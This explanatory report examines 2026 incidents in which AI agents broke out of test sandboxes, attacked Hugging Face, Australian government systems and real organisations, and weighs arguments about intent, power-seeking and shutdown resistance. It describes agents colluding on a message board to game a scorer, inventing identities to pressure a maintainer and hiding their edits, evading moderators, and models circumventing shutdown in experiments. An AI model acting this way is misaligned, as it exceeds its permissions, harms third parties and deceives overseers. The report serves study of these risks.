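A traveller who wants to fly to Lisbon could give an AI agent a narrow goal, such as booking a particular flight, or a broad one, such as arranging her trip. With the broad goal, the agent has to work out that she needs a hotel. If it then asks a second agent to find one, the second agent is pursuing a goal that no human gave it, even though her request started the process.

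When a person asks an agent to make a booking, her control can range from approving each step to seeing only the finished booking. Counting the steps she controlled can mislead, because a few decisions matter far more than the rest. If someone tells an agent which company to rob and the agent does the rest, the robbery was still his idea, even though he did very little of the work.

An owner can supply access by giving the agent a password, or by leaving one in a file where the agent is likely to find it. The owner might also connect the agent to the internet without realising it. At the other extreme, the owner supplies nothing that helps the agent get access, and the agent breaks in.

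Some limits are explicit, such as a list of websites the agent may use. A login page also sets a limit, even if nobody has mentioned it to the agent. Other limits go unstated because people assume everyone understands them. For example, few travellers would think to tell an agent booking their trip not to steal a payment card.

Nobody objects when an agent reloads a page that failed to open, even though it has continued after a block. Continuing after a login page denies access is more serious, and continuing after a person has said no is more serious still. In The New Indian Express, the technologist K Ramarao Kanneganti compares an agent facing a block to a house cleaner who may enter only by the front door. If the door is locked, an older system might stop, a more capable one might look for a spare key, and an even more capable one might try another way in. If he is right, agents may break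 more rules as they become more capable, even if their goals stay the same.

Whether a human could have stopped a system depends on whether there was an off switch and whether anyone knew enough to act before the damage occurred.

### A campaign that people directed

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used its model Claude. It described the campaign two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to a summary of the findings by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

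That percentage covers only who chose and carried out the steps. People decided to spy and used Claude to do it, so this is misuse, however little of the work they did themselves. The case still shows that an AI system can perform most of a real intrusion, but it provides no evidence that a system would start one unasked.

### Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sandbox, with no permitted way to reach the internet or contact the others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a place to leave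 messages for one another, and they got onto the internet.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system, and copied some private test data to a public page. In the following days, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

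In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues came to a different conclusion after reading the agents' written reasoning, the text a model produces for itself before it acts. Most of the agents seemed to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had found a way to produce the correct string for any task. But they had also read the published paper about ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scorer would check how they got the string and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the strings. Instead, they spent days attacking a company to look for clues about how the scorer would check their work.

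It is hard to say who set the agents' goal. OpenAI told them to pass a test, but nobody told them to investigate the scorer. That aim spread from one agent to another through the message board. One agent with a particularly large budget for its task handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents with little budget left sometimes agreed to risk failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

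The instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and said that other approaches would fail. Nobody seems to have named Hugging Face as off limits, but some agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking it was outside the task. One of these held back until another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then carried on. A few agents refused to take part, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in.

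OpenAI could probably have stopped the attack. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also had not switched on its software for monitoring models' reasoning during these tests, and it estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

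The agents' independence also depended on how OpenAI had set them up. When the company later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some conditions.

The finding on motive is the best available, but Wijk and colleagues describe several weaknesses in it. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, and they had agreed to answer only seven questions. They couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to get through some 1,300 very long transcripts. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something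 worse in other circumstances, which is the question that matters most to someone worried about serious harm.

### Anthropic's and AISI's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, three in total. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests had misunderstood each other. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look, so the models had some reason to treat the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

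The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but carried on each time. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's network. It had written early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke into a third company and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

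Mythos 5 also tried several ways to get money for a phone number, and all of them failed. It could break into a security company but couldn't raise a small sum, so a system that is good at one substitute for hands and resources may not be good at the others.

Anthropic hopes that newer models respond more appropriately, but says it needs more tests to be confident. That caution is justified, because there was only one incident for each model. In any case, nobody was watching closely enough to intervene. The earliest incidents happened in April, about three months before the search, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

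AISI, by contrast, had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity task by seven models in July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The figure for Mythos 5 may overstate how often it would start such behaviour by itself, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

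In the most serious run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused. Other attempts included sending harmful files to real people, one of whom suspected a trick and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

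Nobody had told the agents to stay off real systems or to avoid deceiving people. A mistake in the instructions also led some agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. The mistake doesn't fully explain what they did, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

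### The Medicare portal

Live Science reports that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching public healthcare spending broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and three other government systems, after running into blocks while it looked for information. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The service holds combined statistics and is separate from the systems that contain individual claims and payments. Australia's government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it, and a parliamentary inquiry is examining the case.

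This incident is important because nobody had asked the agent to attack anything. In the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases, the developers had told agents to attack something, and the agents attacked the wrong target or used the wrong means. However, much less is public about this agent's instructions and reasoning than in the Hugging Face case, so it is harder to tell whether it recognised that it was breaking in.

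A smaller incident also began with a harmless request. According to Anadolu, an Australian man reportedly asked an agent to get him into a popular Pilates class, and the agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list.

### The five cases compared

| | Espionage campaign | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests |
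|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | A state-sponsored group | People set a research task | OpenAI set a hacking test; the agents added the aim of fooling the scorer | People set a hacking exercise | AISI set a hacking exercise |
| Who chose the steps? | Mostly Claude | The agent | The agents, often by instructing each other | The models | The agents |
| Who supplied the access? | The group gave Claude the work; Claude did most of the breaking in | The agent broke in | The agents broke out of their sandboxes and into Hugging Face | People left the internet on by mistake; the models broke in | AISI allowed internet use; the agents made false identities |
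| Had anyone stated a limit? | Yes, through Claude's safeguards | The site's own blocks; no instruction reported | Yes, on the method | No limit on where to look, and a false statement that there was no internet | No |
| Did it go on after a block? | Unclear | Yes | Yes, though a few agents refused | Yes, but one model stopped when it judged the target real | Yes, even after a public challenge |
| Could a human have stopped it? | Yes, and Anthropic did | Unclear | Probably, but OpenAI missed the signs | Yes, but nobody noticed | Yes, and AISI did after three days |
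| What was the damage? | Intrusions into a few organisations | Access to four government systems | Stolen credentials and some private data | Intrusions into three organisations, and harmful code on 15 systems | None found |

None of these cases caused serious harm as defined earlier. Nobody died, and no country suffered damage on a national scale. In this report's terms, the cases were footholds or attempts to gain them. Live Science reports that OpenAI has since said its agents affected dozens of third parties, and that Hugging Face was the most serious case it had identified.

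The incident is poor evidence of how much harm the 700 cooperating agents could have done if harm had been useful to them. A sceptic can fairly point out that even that many agents didn't hurt anybody, but the agents weren't trying to. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

### Warning shots, or software without limits

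OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and evidence that without proper safeguards, capable agents can work around technical controls and take dangerous actions "that no human directed". People who agree emphasise who chose the steps in the attack and whether the agents continued after being blocked. According to DW, Hugging Face also focused on the steps, saying that an autonomous system had driven the attack "end to end".

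Others put more weight on who set the goal, who supplied the access and whether anyone had stated a limit. *The 'War Games' Problem* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026), an essay by a scholar of technology law and ethics, says, "AI agents don't go rogue. That's something only humans do." It argues that people who don't specify what software may do shouldn't be surprised when it tries every option to reach its goal. The title refers to a 1983 film in which a teenager asks a military computer to play a nuclear war game. The essay objects to headlines about rogue agents because they suggest that the companies could have done little to prevent the attacks.

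AISI's case supports this argument well, since AISI lists the missing instructions among the causes. Anthropic also thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly said which systems they could attack. But the argument is weaker for the Hugging Face case, because the agents knew the test allowed only one method and worked hard to get around that rule. OpenAI later dropped the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it didn't reliably stay within the scope of its tasks. Clear limits seem to help, but developers can't assume an agent will follow them.

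A defender of the essay could reply that an instruction is only a request, and that OpenAI should have enforced the limit with better sandboxes and active monitoring. That is a reasonable criticism of OpenAI, but a defender who makes it also concedes that the agents would go past a limit they had understood, which is much of what people mean by a warning shot.

Anthropic and OpenAI similarly classify their own incidents differently. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because its models had false information about where they were. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Both judgments fit the facts fairly well, though Anthropic's is harder to defend for Opus 4.7, which carried on after it recognised that its target was real.

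Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued in 2025 that people could keep AI under control without first aligning it, have changed part of their view. According to The Indian Express, they now accept that companies have been worse at basic controls than they expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. They argue that preventing a loss of control requires both better alignment and stronger external safeguards. But they don't think people are losing control, because the agents were still working on assigned tasks, humans could intervene, and there is little evidence that the agents have lasting goals of their own.

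Humans' ability to intervene is less reassuring if AI agents adapt to the intervention. Fortune (2026) describes a report by independent researchers who found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki, where they exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others. Evading a moderator is still far from resisting a shutdown, and the moderators could still delete pages.

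### Thickstun and Schneier

Two experts who spoke to Anadolu largely agree on what happened but draw different conclusions. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers such incidents an alignment problem, in which a system pursues its objective in a way its operator didn't intend. He warns against treating each one as evidence of "rogue AI", and says that the science-fiction scenario of machines escaping human control "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass". He is also suspicious of the companies' accounts, because firms like OpenAI benefit from making their systems sound powerful. He argues that such talk attracts investors and may lead to regulation that puts the large companies at the centre.

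Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at Harvard, thinks there are now too many incidents to dismiss as publicity. He says what began as an interesting case is now "happening everywhere". Like Thickstun, he doesn't believe the agents are malicious. He compares them to the genie in folklore that grants a wish in a way the person didn't want. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), he describes AISI's case as "genie behavior".

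Schneier has the better argument about publicity. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and it admitted in its report that its monitoring was inadequate. Australia's government had no reason to flatter OpenAI either. But Thickstun's suspicion still applies to how the companies interpret events. A company can report a break-in accurately and still describe it in a way that makes its product sound formidable, such as by calling it a "warning shot".

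"Everywhere" is also an exaggeration. Many of the known incidents, including the one Meta disclosed in August, happened during tests in which developers had turned off the usual safeguards. The Pilates booking is an exception if the report is accurate, because it came from ordinary use. Nobody has published how often such incidents happen in ordinary use, so it is unclear how typical the booking is.

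### What the word "rogue" decides

People disagree partly because they define "rogue" differently. Some call a system rogue if it does things its operators didn't authorise, and the agents in the Medicare, Hugging Face and AISI cases meet that definition. Others use the word only for a system that turns against its operators with aims of its own, and there is little evidence that any of these agents did. Eryk Salvaggio, a Cambridge University researcher cited by The Indian Express, warns that words such as "rogue", "scheming" and "deceptive" can lead people to assume intentions that the behaviour doesn't establish.

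Calling a system autonomous or a tool may also affect whom people blame. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that companies describe their systems as autonomous when the harm is spectacular, and as mere tools when it is mundane and traceable to a user. She thinks both descriptions shift responsibility away from the company. But even when a system chooses its steps largely on its own, that doesn't excuse the people who gave it access or failed to watch it. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney, told Live Science that she doesn't think a company can avoid responsibility by saying the AI acted on its own.

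Both sides can agree that people gave the Hugging Face agents their original task, that no human told them to attack the company, and that OpenAI had the tools to notice sooner. They disagree about what would happen with better controls, and the incident can't settle that because OpenAI's monitors were off. If agents broke through a well-tested sandbox while people were watching and trying to stop them, it would be much harder to blame the outcome on missing limits. The incidents of 2026 would look more like the result of careless testing if agents with clear limits and working monitors rarely caused trouble over several years of ordinary use.

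## Whether serious harm requires intent

Many people who accept that an AI agent could break into a power company still doubt that it would use the access to hurt anybody, because they think a machine has no grudges or ambitions. In three published arguments, this doubt becomes a general reason not to worry.

The philosopher John Searle argued from consciousness in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a 2014 review for The New York Review of Books of two books, one of them Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes the main passages. In outline:

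1. A computer could set out to destroy people only if its malice were real.
2. Malice is real only in something conscious.
3. Computers are not conscious. They only behave as if they had beliefs and desires, because people designed them that way.
4. Therefore computers will not rise up and kill us "all by themselves".

In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, argue from evolution.

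1. Intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't supply them.
2. Animals try to survive and dominate because natural selection built those drives into them.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. Therefore they will have no such drives, and will serve whatever goals people give them.

Zador and LeCun point out that female orangutans, though clever, do not seek dominance, and that female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy. They think the wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

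In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, an essay on the website of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, Saba bases an argument on what a plan requires.

1. To do harm as an agent does, and not as a hurricane does, a system must carry out a plan with several subgoals.
2. Before it moves on to the second subgoal, it must know that it has achieved the first.
3. To know that, it must be able to decide what is true.
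4. A large language model cannot decide what is true.
5. Therefore a large language model cannot do this kind of harm.

### Malice without a mind

Searle's second premise may be right about what the word "malice" means. His first premise is weak, because a system can work towards people's deaths without malice in that sense. It needs only functional intent, which doesn't depend on feeling anything.

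Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, makes this objection using Searle's own concessions. In Searle's thought experiment, a person in a room follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and gives sensible answers in Chinese without understanding a word. Searle concludes that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. But he accepted that a program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. A person can form the desire to wipe out humanity and act on it, so the duplicate could form whatever internal state plays the same role, which Häggström calls a "z-desire" (z for zombie), and act in the same way.

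Häggström's other example is a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions by playing many fast games against itself. It may come to put both rooks on the same file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. Searle would say that the program has no real desire to put them there, but its opponent still has to respond to the rooks.

Someone can even share Searle's view of machine minds and think it beside the point. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, wrote to The New York Review of Books that digital systems can't think or know, but that the pressing problem is what our surroundings increasingly enable them to achieve. He wasn't warning about a robot uprising, and he thought such systems were no cleverer than a toaster. Floridi thus separated the question of what a machine understands from the question of what it can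 do.

The absence of feeling doesn't show that a system is safe. Searle's argument counts against stories in which a computer becomes conscious, resents its makers and rebels, but Bostrom's case doesn't depend on them. MIRI notes that Bostrom defined superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness.

### Survival as a means

Zador and LeCun's argument is harder to answer because it concerns what a system would do as well as what it would feel. They may well be right that nobody has given AI systems a survival instinct. The usual reply is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running anyway, because continuing to run helps it achieve that goal.

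Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he gave the example of a program whose goal is to play good chess, which should try to stay on because it can't play while turned off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) makes a similar argument about resources. Most goals need physical resources and computing power, and having more usually allows a better result.

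In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the general claim the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some intermediate goals would help achieve a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. Few people feel an urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want. If he is right, Zador and LeCun have ruled out only an urge to survive, and a system could still resist shutdown because being shut down would get in the way of its other goals.

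The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the standard example, a robot that fetches coffee, in an online exchange that followed the *Scientific American* article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. The robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering a coffee and nothing for anything else. Somebody in the corridor might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If the chance of being switched off is 1%, leaving the person alone gives the robot an expected reward of 0.99, and pressing the button gives it a reward of 1. A robot that maximises its reward will therefore press the button, however small the chance of shutdown, even though nobody gave it hatred or a fear of death.

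LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. If a coffee is worth 1 point to the robot and the designers subtract 5 points for disabling a person, pressing the button gives the robot 1 − 5 = −4, so it leaves the person alone.

He also objected that the robot has no further reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. We can test this by making the job longer. Suppose the robot must deliver 1,000 coffees over several years, with the same 1% chance that somebody permanently switches it off before the first. Leaving the person alone gives an expected 990 coffees, while pressing the button gives 1,000 − 5 = 995, so the robot presses it. With 100 coffees, the figures are 99 and 95, so it doesn't. In general, if *q* is the chance of shutdown, *N* the number of coffees and *c* the penalty, the robot presses the button whenever *qN* is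 greater than *c*.

This formula partly supports both sides. For any job of limited size, a large enough penalty protects the person. With a penalty of a million coffees, the robot would not attack anyone unless it had an order for more than 100 million. But a penalty that is safe for a small job may fail for a large or open-ended one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) accepts that survival helps the coffee robot only until it has fetched the coffee, and bases its case for concern on systems with much broader goals.

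Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. Pressing the button is worse for the robot than accepting a 1% chance of shutdown if it carries a 5% chance that somebody destroys the robot. He added that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field and leave people alone. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. His answer is good, and it also shows a weakness in LeCun's safeguard, because a penalty for hurting people does not discourage a robot from quietly disabling its switch.

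A goal can also lead to harm when a system has no use for survival or power. In a passage MIRI quotes, Russell points out that a system optimising some variables will often push the ones its objective leaves out to extreme values. If a water company told such a system to minimise the company's electricity bill without mentioning water pressure, the best solution would be to leave the pumps off.

### From useful to likely

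Russell's arithmetic is correct, but it describes a robot with one goal and a convenient button. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who apply it to real systems often run three claims together:

- Power would help an agent achieve many possible goals.
- Many agents would in fact pursue power.
- They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

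Thorstad argues that the usual defences of instrumental convergence support the claim that power would help an AI system achieve many goals much better than the claim that the system would try to rule the world. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Far fewer people would want to rule the world than would rob a bank. An AI system might likewise have several goals, some of which count against seizing power.

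He also thinks language models are less likely than the coffee robot to take an instruction to a harmful extreme, because they understand much of what people mean. A model running the water company, for example, would probably know that people need water. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

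The point about understanding is fair, but a model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what it will do as an agent. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 carried on after it recognised that its target was real. But a few agents in the Hugging Face case refused on ethical grounds to join the attack, something the coffee robot could never have done. These cases suggest that models have something like competing goals, but those goals don't reliably determine what the models do.

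Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may have little predictive value, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power until we know its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, so it is least informative about current systems and would become more informative if systems came close to being able to take over.

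People who accept the argument from instrumental goals sometimes describe it as if it were about feelings. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton summed up an experiment on a chatbot as "They want to survive like we do". The instructions had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs. When the reporter asked whether the model had a survival instinct, Hinton gave the argument from instrumental goals, which doesn't require the model to want anything as we do. A sceptic who hears only his first remark will reasonably answer with Zador and LeCun's point about evolution, and miss the stronger argument.

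### Whether a plan requires knowing what is true

If Saba's argument showed that a language model can't carry out a harmful plan, it would also show that one can't book a flight. That plan has subgoals too, since the agent must find a seat before it can pay for one. But agents can carry out plans with subgoals, and they have completed even AISI's hardest simulated attack.

When one of these agents tried a password, it either got in or received an error message, and it only had to use that result to choose a sensible next step. This didn't require a general ability to tell truth from falsehood. Saba was writing about what he calls "passive" language models, which produce text and stop, and his argument is more plausible for those than for a model that gets feedback from its tools.

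He has still identified a real weakness. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep working until they have produced a requested number of distinct, valid items, such as particular things found in a collection of code. Agents often took sensible individual steps but submitted the same item twice or claimed to have finished when they hadn't. When the researchers added software that tracked progress for the model, agents succeeded 69 to 78% of the time on the collection tasks and stopped submitting duplicates. On another kind of task, a similar addition raised success from zero to between 25 and 50%.

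So a fairly simple program outside the model can do some of the checking that Saba thinks a model can't do. But the improved agents still failed often, even though they had an external way to check which items were valid. Many steps in a harmful plan have no such check. An agent can find out at once whether a password works, but it may never find out whether a bank clerk believed its story or called the police. Saba's argument therefore gives some reason to doubt plans that depend on judging people correctly, but little reason to doubt plans whose steps a computer can confirm.

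An agent with false beliefs can still cause harm. Mythos 5 broke into a real network while believing it was in a simulation, and a mistaken belief about scoring helped cause the attack on Hugging Face. A system that carries out individual steps competently but misunderstands its situation may do more damage than an equally competent system that understands it.

### Harm with no hostile system behind it

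Some people who worry about AI think the debate about a system's intent leaves out a simpler danger. Suppose a spy agency has a system that is superb at breaking into networks and writing propaganda but never sets itself a goal. The agency's officers set the goals, choose the targets, decide when to wait and work out how to avoid attention. If the officers and the system together could cause a catastrophe, the system's lack of aims wouldn't matter. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, did its damage this way, though on a much smaller scale.

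In the exchange with LeCun and Russell, Yoshua Bengio raised a similar concern. He asked how anyone could guarantee that no human would release dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed, even if researchers solved the problem of giving machines the right goals. He noted that this danger doesn't require superintelligent machines.

The spy agency example doesn't answer the three sceptics, because all of them set misuse aside. Searle found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. Zador and LeCun wrote that AI "almost certainly" will be weaponised. Saba excluded harm that people do by misusing things such as knives or nuclear energy. The example does refute the broader conclusion that AI without intent is nothing to worry about, which readers may easily draw from an article that tells them not to fear the Terminator. But it can't show that an AI system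 would cause serious harm that no human intended.

Institutional failure is different, because nobody intends the harm. Imagine that every electricity company in a country relies on the same program to forecast demand. During a cold spell unlike anything in its training data, the program forecasts far too little demand. The companies have all dismissed the staff who might have noticed, and the country goes without power for two weeks. If the blackout killed thousands of people, it would be serious harm that neither the program nor any person intended.

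A sceptic may reasonably call this an ordinary engineering disaster, like the collapse of a badly designed bridge. People gave the program its role, could have kept a backup, and can repair the fault without the program working against them. By contrast, one of the agents on the German programming wiki helped the others get round the moderators. So serious harm doesn't require functional intent, but functional intent makes the harm harder to stop, because the system may adapt to people's attempts to stop it.

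Intent also matters more as the harm gets larger. A single failure could cause a long blackout, but Vermeer's team at RAND considered extinction implausible unless someone or something deliberately tried to cause it.

### Whether models have lasting goals

A campaign that takes months needs something to sustain it. LeCun's objection to the coffee robot therefore raises the question of whether existing systems have goals that last beyond their current task, which researchers can investigate.

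Chai and Railton write that, for now, humans mostly set the end goals of AI agents, which can choose only subgoals and plans. They add that being an agent doesn't require this limit, since people and animals revise their end goals. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes language models as taking their objectives from the latest prompt instead of carrying them over. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise finds that most current systems respond to prompts without keeping stable goals between interactions.

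*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to wander from the goal it was given. *Technical Report* (2025) tested for it by having agents work on a single long task for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), about the length of a novel. All the agents tended to drift more when the task was long and required them to adapt, and when something in the environment pushed them towards another goal. Some kept to their original goal much better than others.

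*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent agents, told to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund, mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when the researchers gave them a record of earlier work by weaker agents that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too instead of correcting course. Keeping to an assigned goal more reliably is useful if the goal is good, but makes an agent more dangerous if the goal is bad. Because people assigned the goals in these experiments, the results don't show that any agent had a lasting goal of its own.

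Resistance to shutdown might seem better evidence of such a goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and continued in 88 to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when told that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

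The models may have resisted shutdown simply to finish the maths. Thorstad points out that most of the difficulty in getting models to comply came from one of the 13, and that the task involved no serious harm. He also cites follow-up work at Google DeepMind with three leading models, which stopped resisting completely when the researchers explained how to shut themselves down. They also stopped when told that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A model with a strong goal of surviving should have resisted more when told this, unless it was hiding the goal or recognised the test. The results are better explained by models trying to finish a task than by a lasting goal of surviving, but they come from older models and a narrow set of tests.

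Researchers also have no established way to tell what an agent's goals are, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The paper combines tests of behaviour with an examination of the model's internals. The researchers studied an agent finding its way across a simple grid, and found inside the model a rough map of where the agent and its destination were. Detecting a hidden plan in an agent with access to thousands of computers would be much harder.

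On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that current agents show little sign of lasting goals. That makes a sustained campaign by one system less likely. It is less reassuring about harm that takes only a few hours, because an agent can already pursue one assigned task for longer than that.

A goal can also last without any one model retaining it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of persistence that people tend to treat as one. An agent might resume a paused task, store memories, or keep passwords and permissions after the original job has ended, and having one of these abilities doesn't imply having the others. In AISI's tests, later agents reused an earlier one's accounts, and in the Hugging Face case an aim spread through the agents' message board. Bostrom suggested in 2012 that software able to copy itself might have less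 reason to preserve any particular copy than to preserve its goal. The message board lasted only days, but it suggests that testing one agent at a time could miss a goal that survives in the messages and files agents leave for each other.

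## How opinions about the risk go with views of autonomy and intent

Surveys and experiments suggest that people who worry about AI tend to think it can act independently, while people who don't worry tend to see it as a tool. The connection is looser than that summary implies, and it is hard to say which belief comes first. The studies also provide little evidence about the claim that AI is harmless because it has no hands or money, since none of them set out to measure how many people believe it.

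### Reasons people give for not worrying

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that urged the world to make it a priority to keep AI from wiping out humanity, and that ranked this danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,101 American adults whether they agreed, and why. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed (about 31%) into themes, with some comments counting towards more than one.

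| Reason given | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't sentient, intelligent or autonomous enough to do harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI isn't physical | 0.6% |

The last row represents two people. One wrote that AI could take over only "if AI is given a physical presence". The other doubted both motive and ability, asking why AI would want humans extinct and how it could manage that without a body. Several comments about sentience resemble Searle's argument. One person thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because it doesn't feel emotion. Among the comments about control, one person who admitted not fully understanding AI asked why nobody could just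 shut off the computer.

Only two of the 342 said that AI needs a body to be dangerous, but more may think so. The survey asked for a brief explanation, so most people probably wrote down whatever came to mind first. The statement mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, which invited them to compare AI with other problems. Rethink Priorities also counted only what people said explicitly. Somebody who wrote that AI won't cause extinction may have thought so because it has no hands, but the comment would count only under "AI won't cause extinction".

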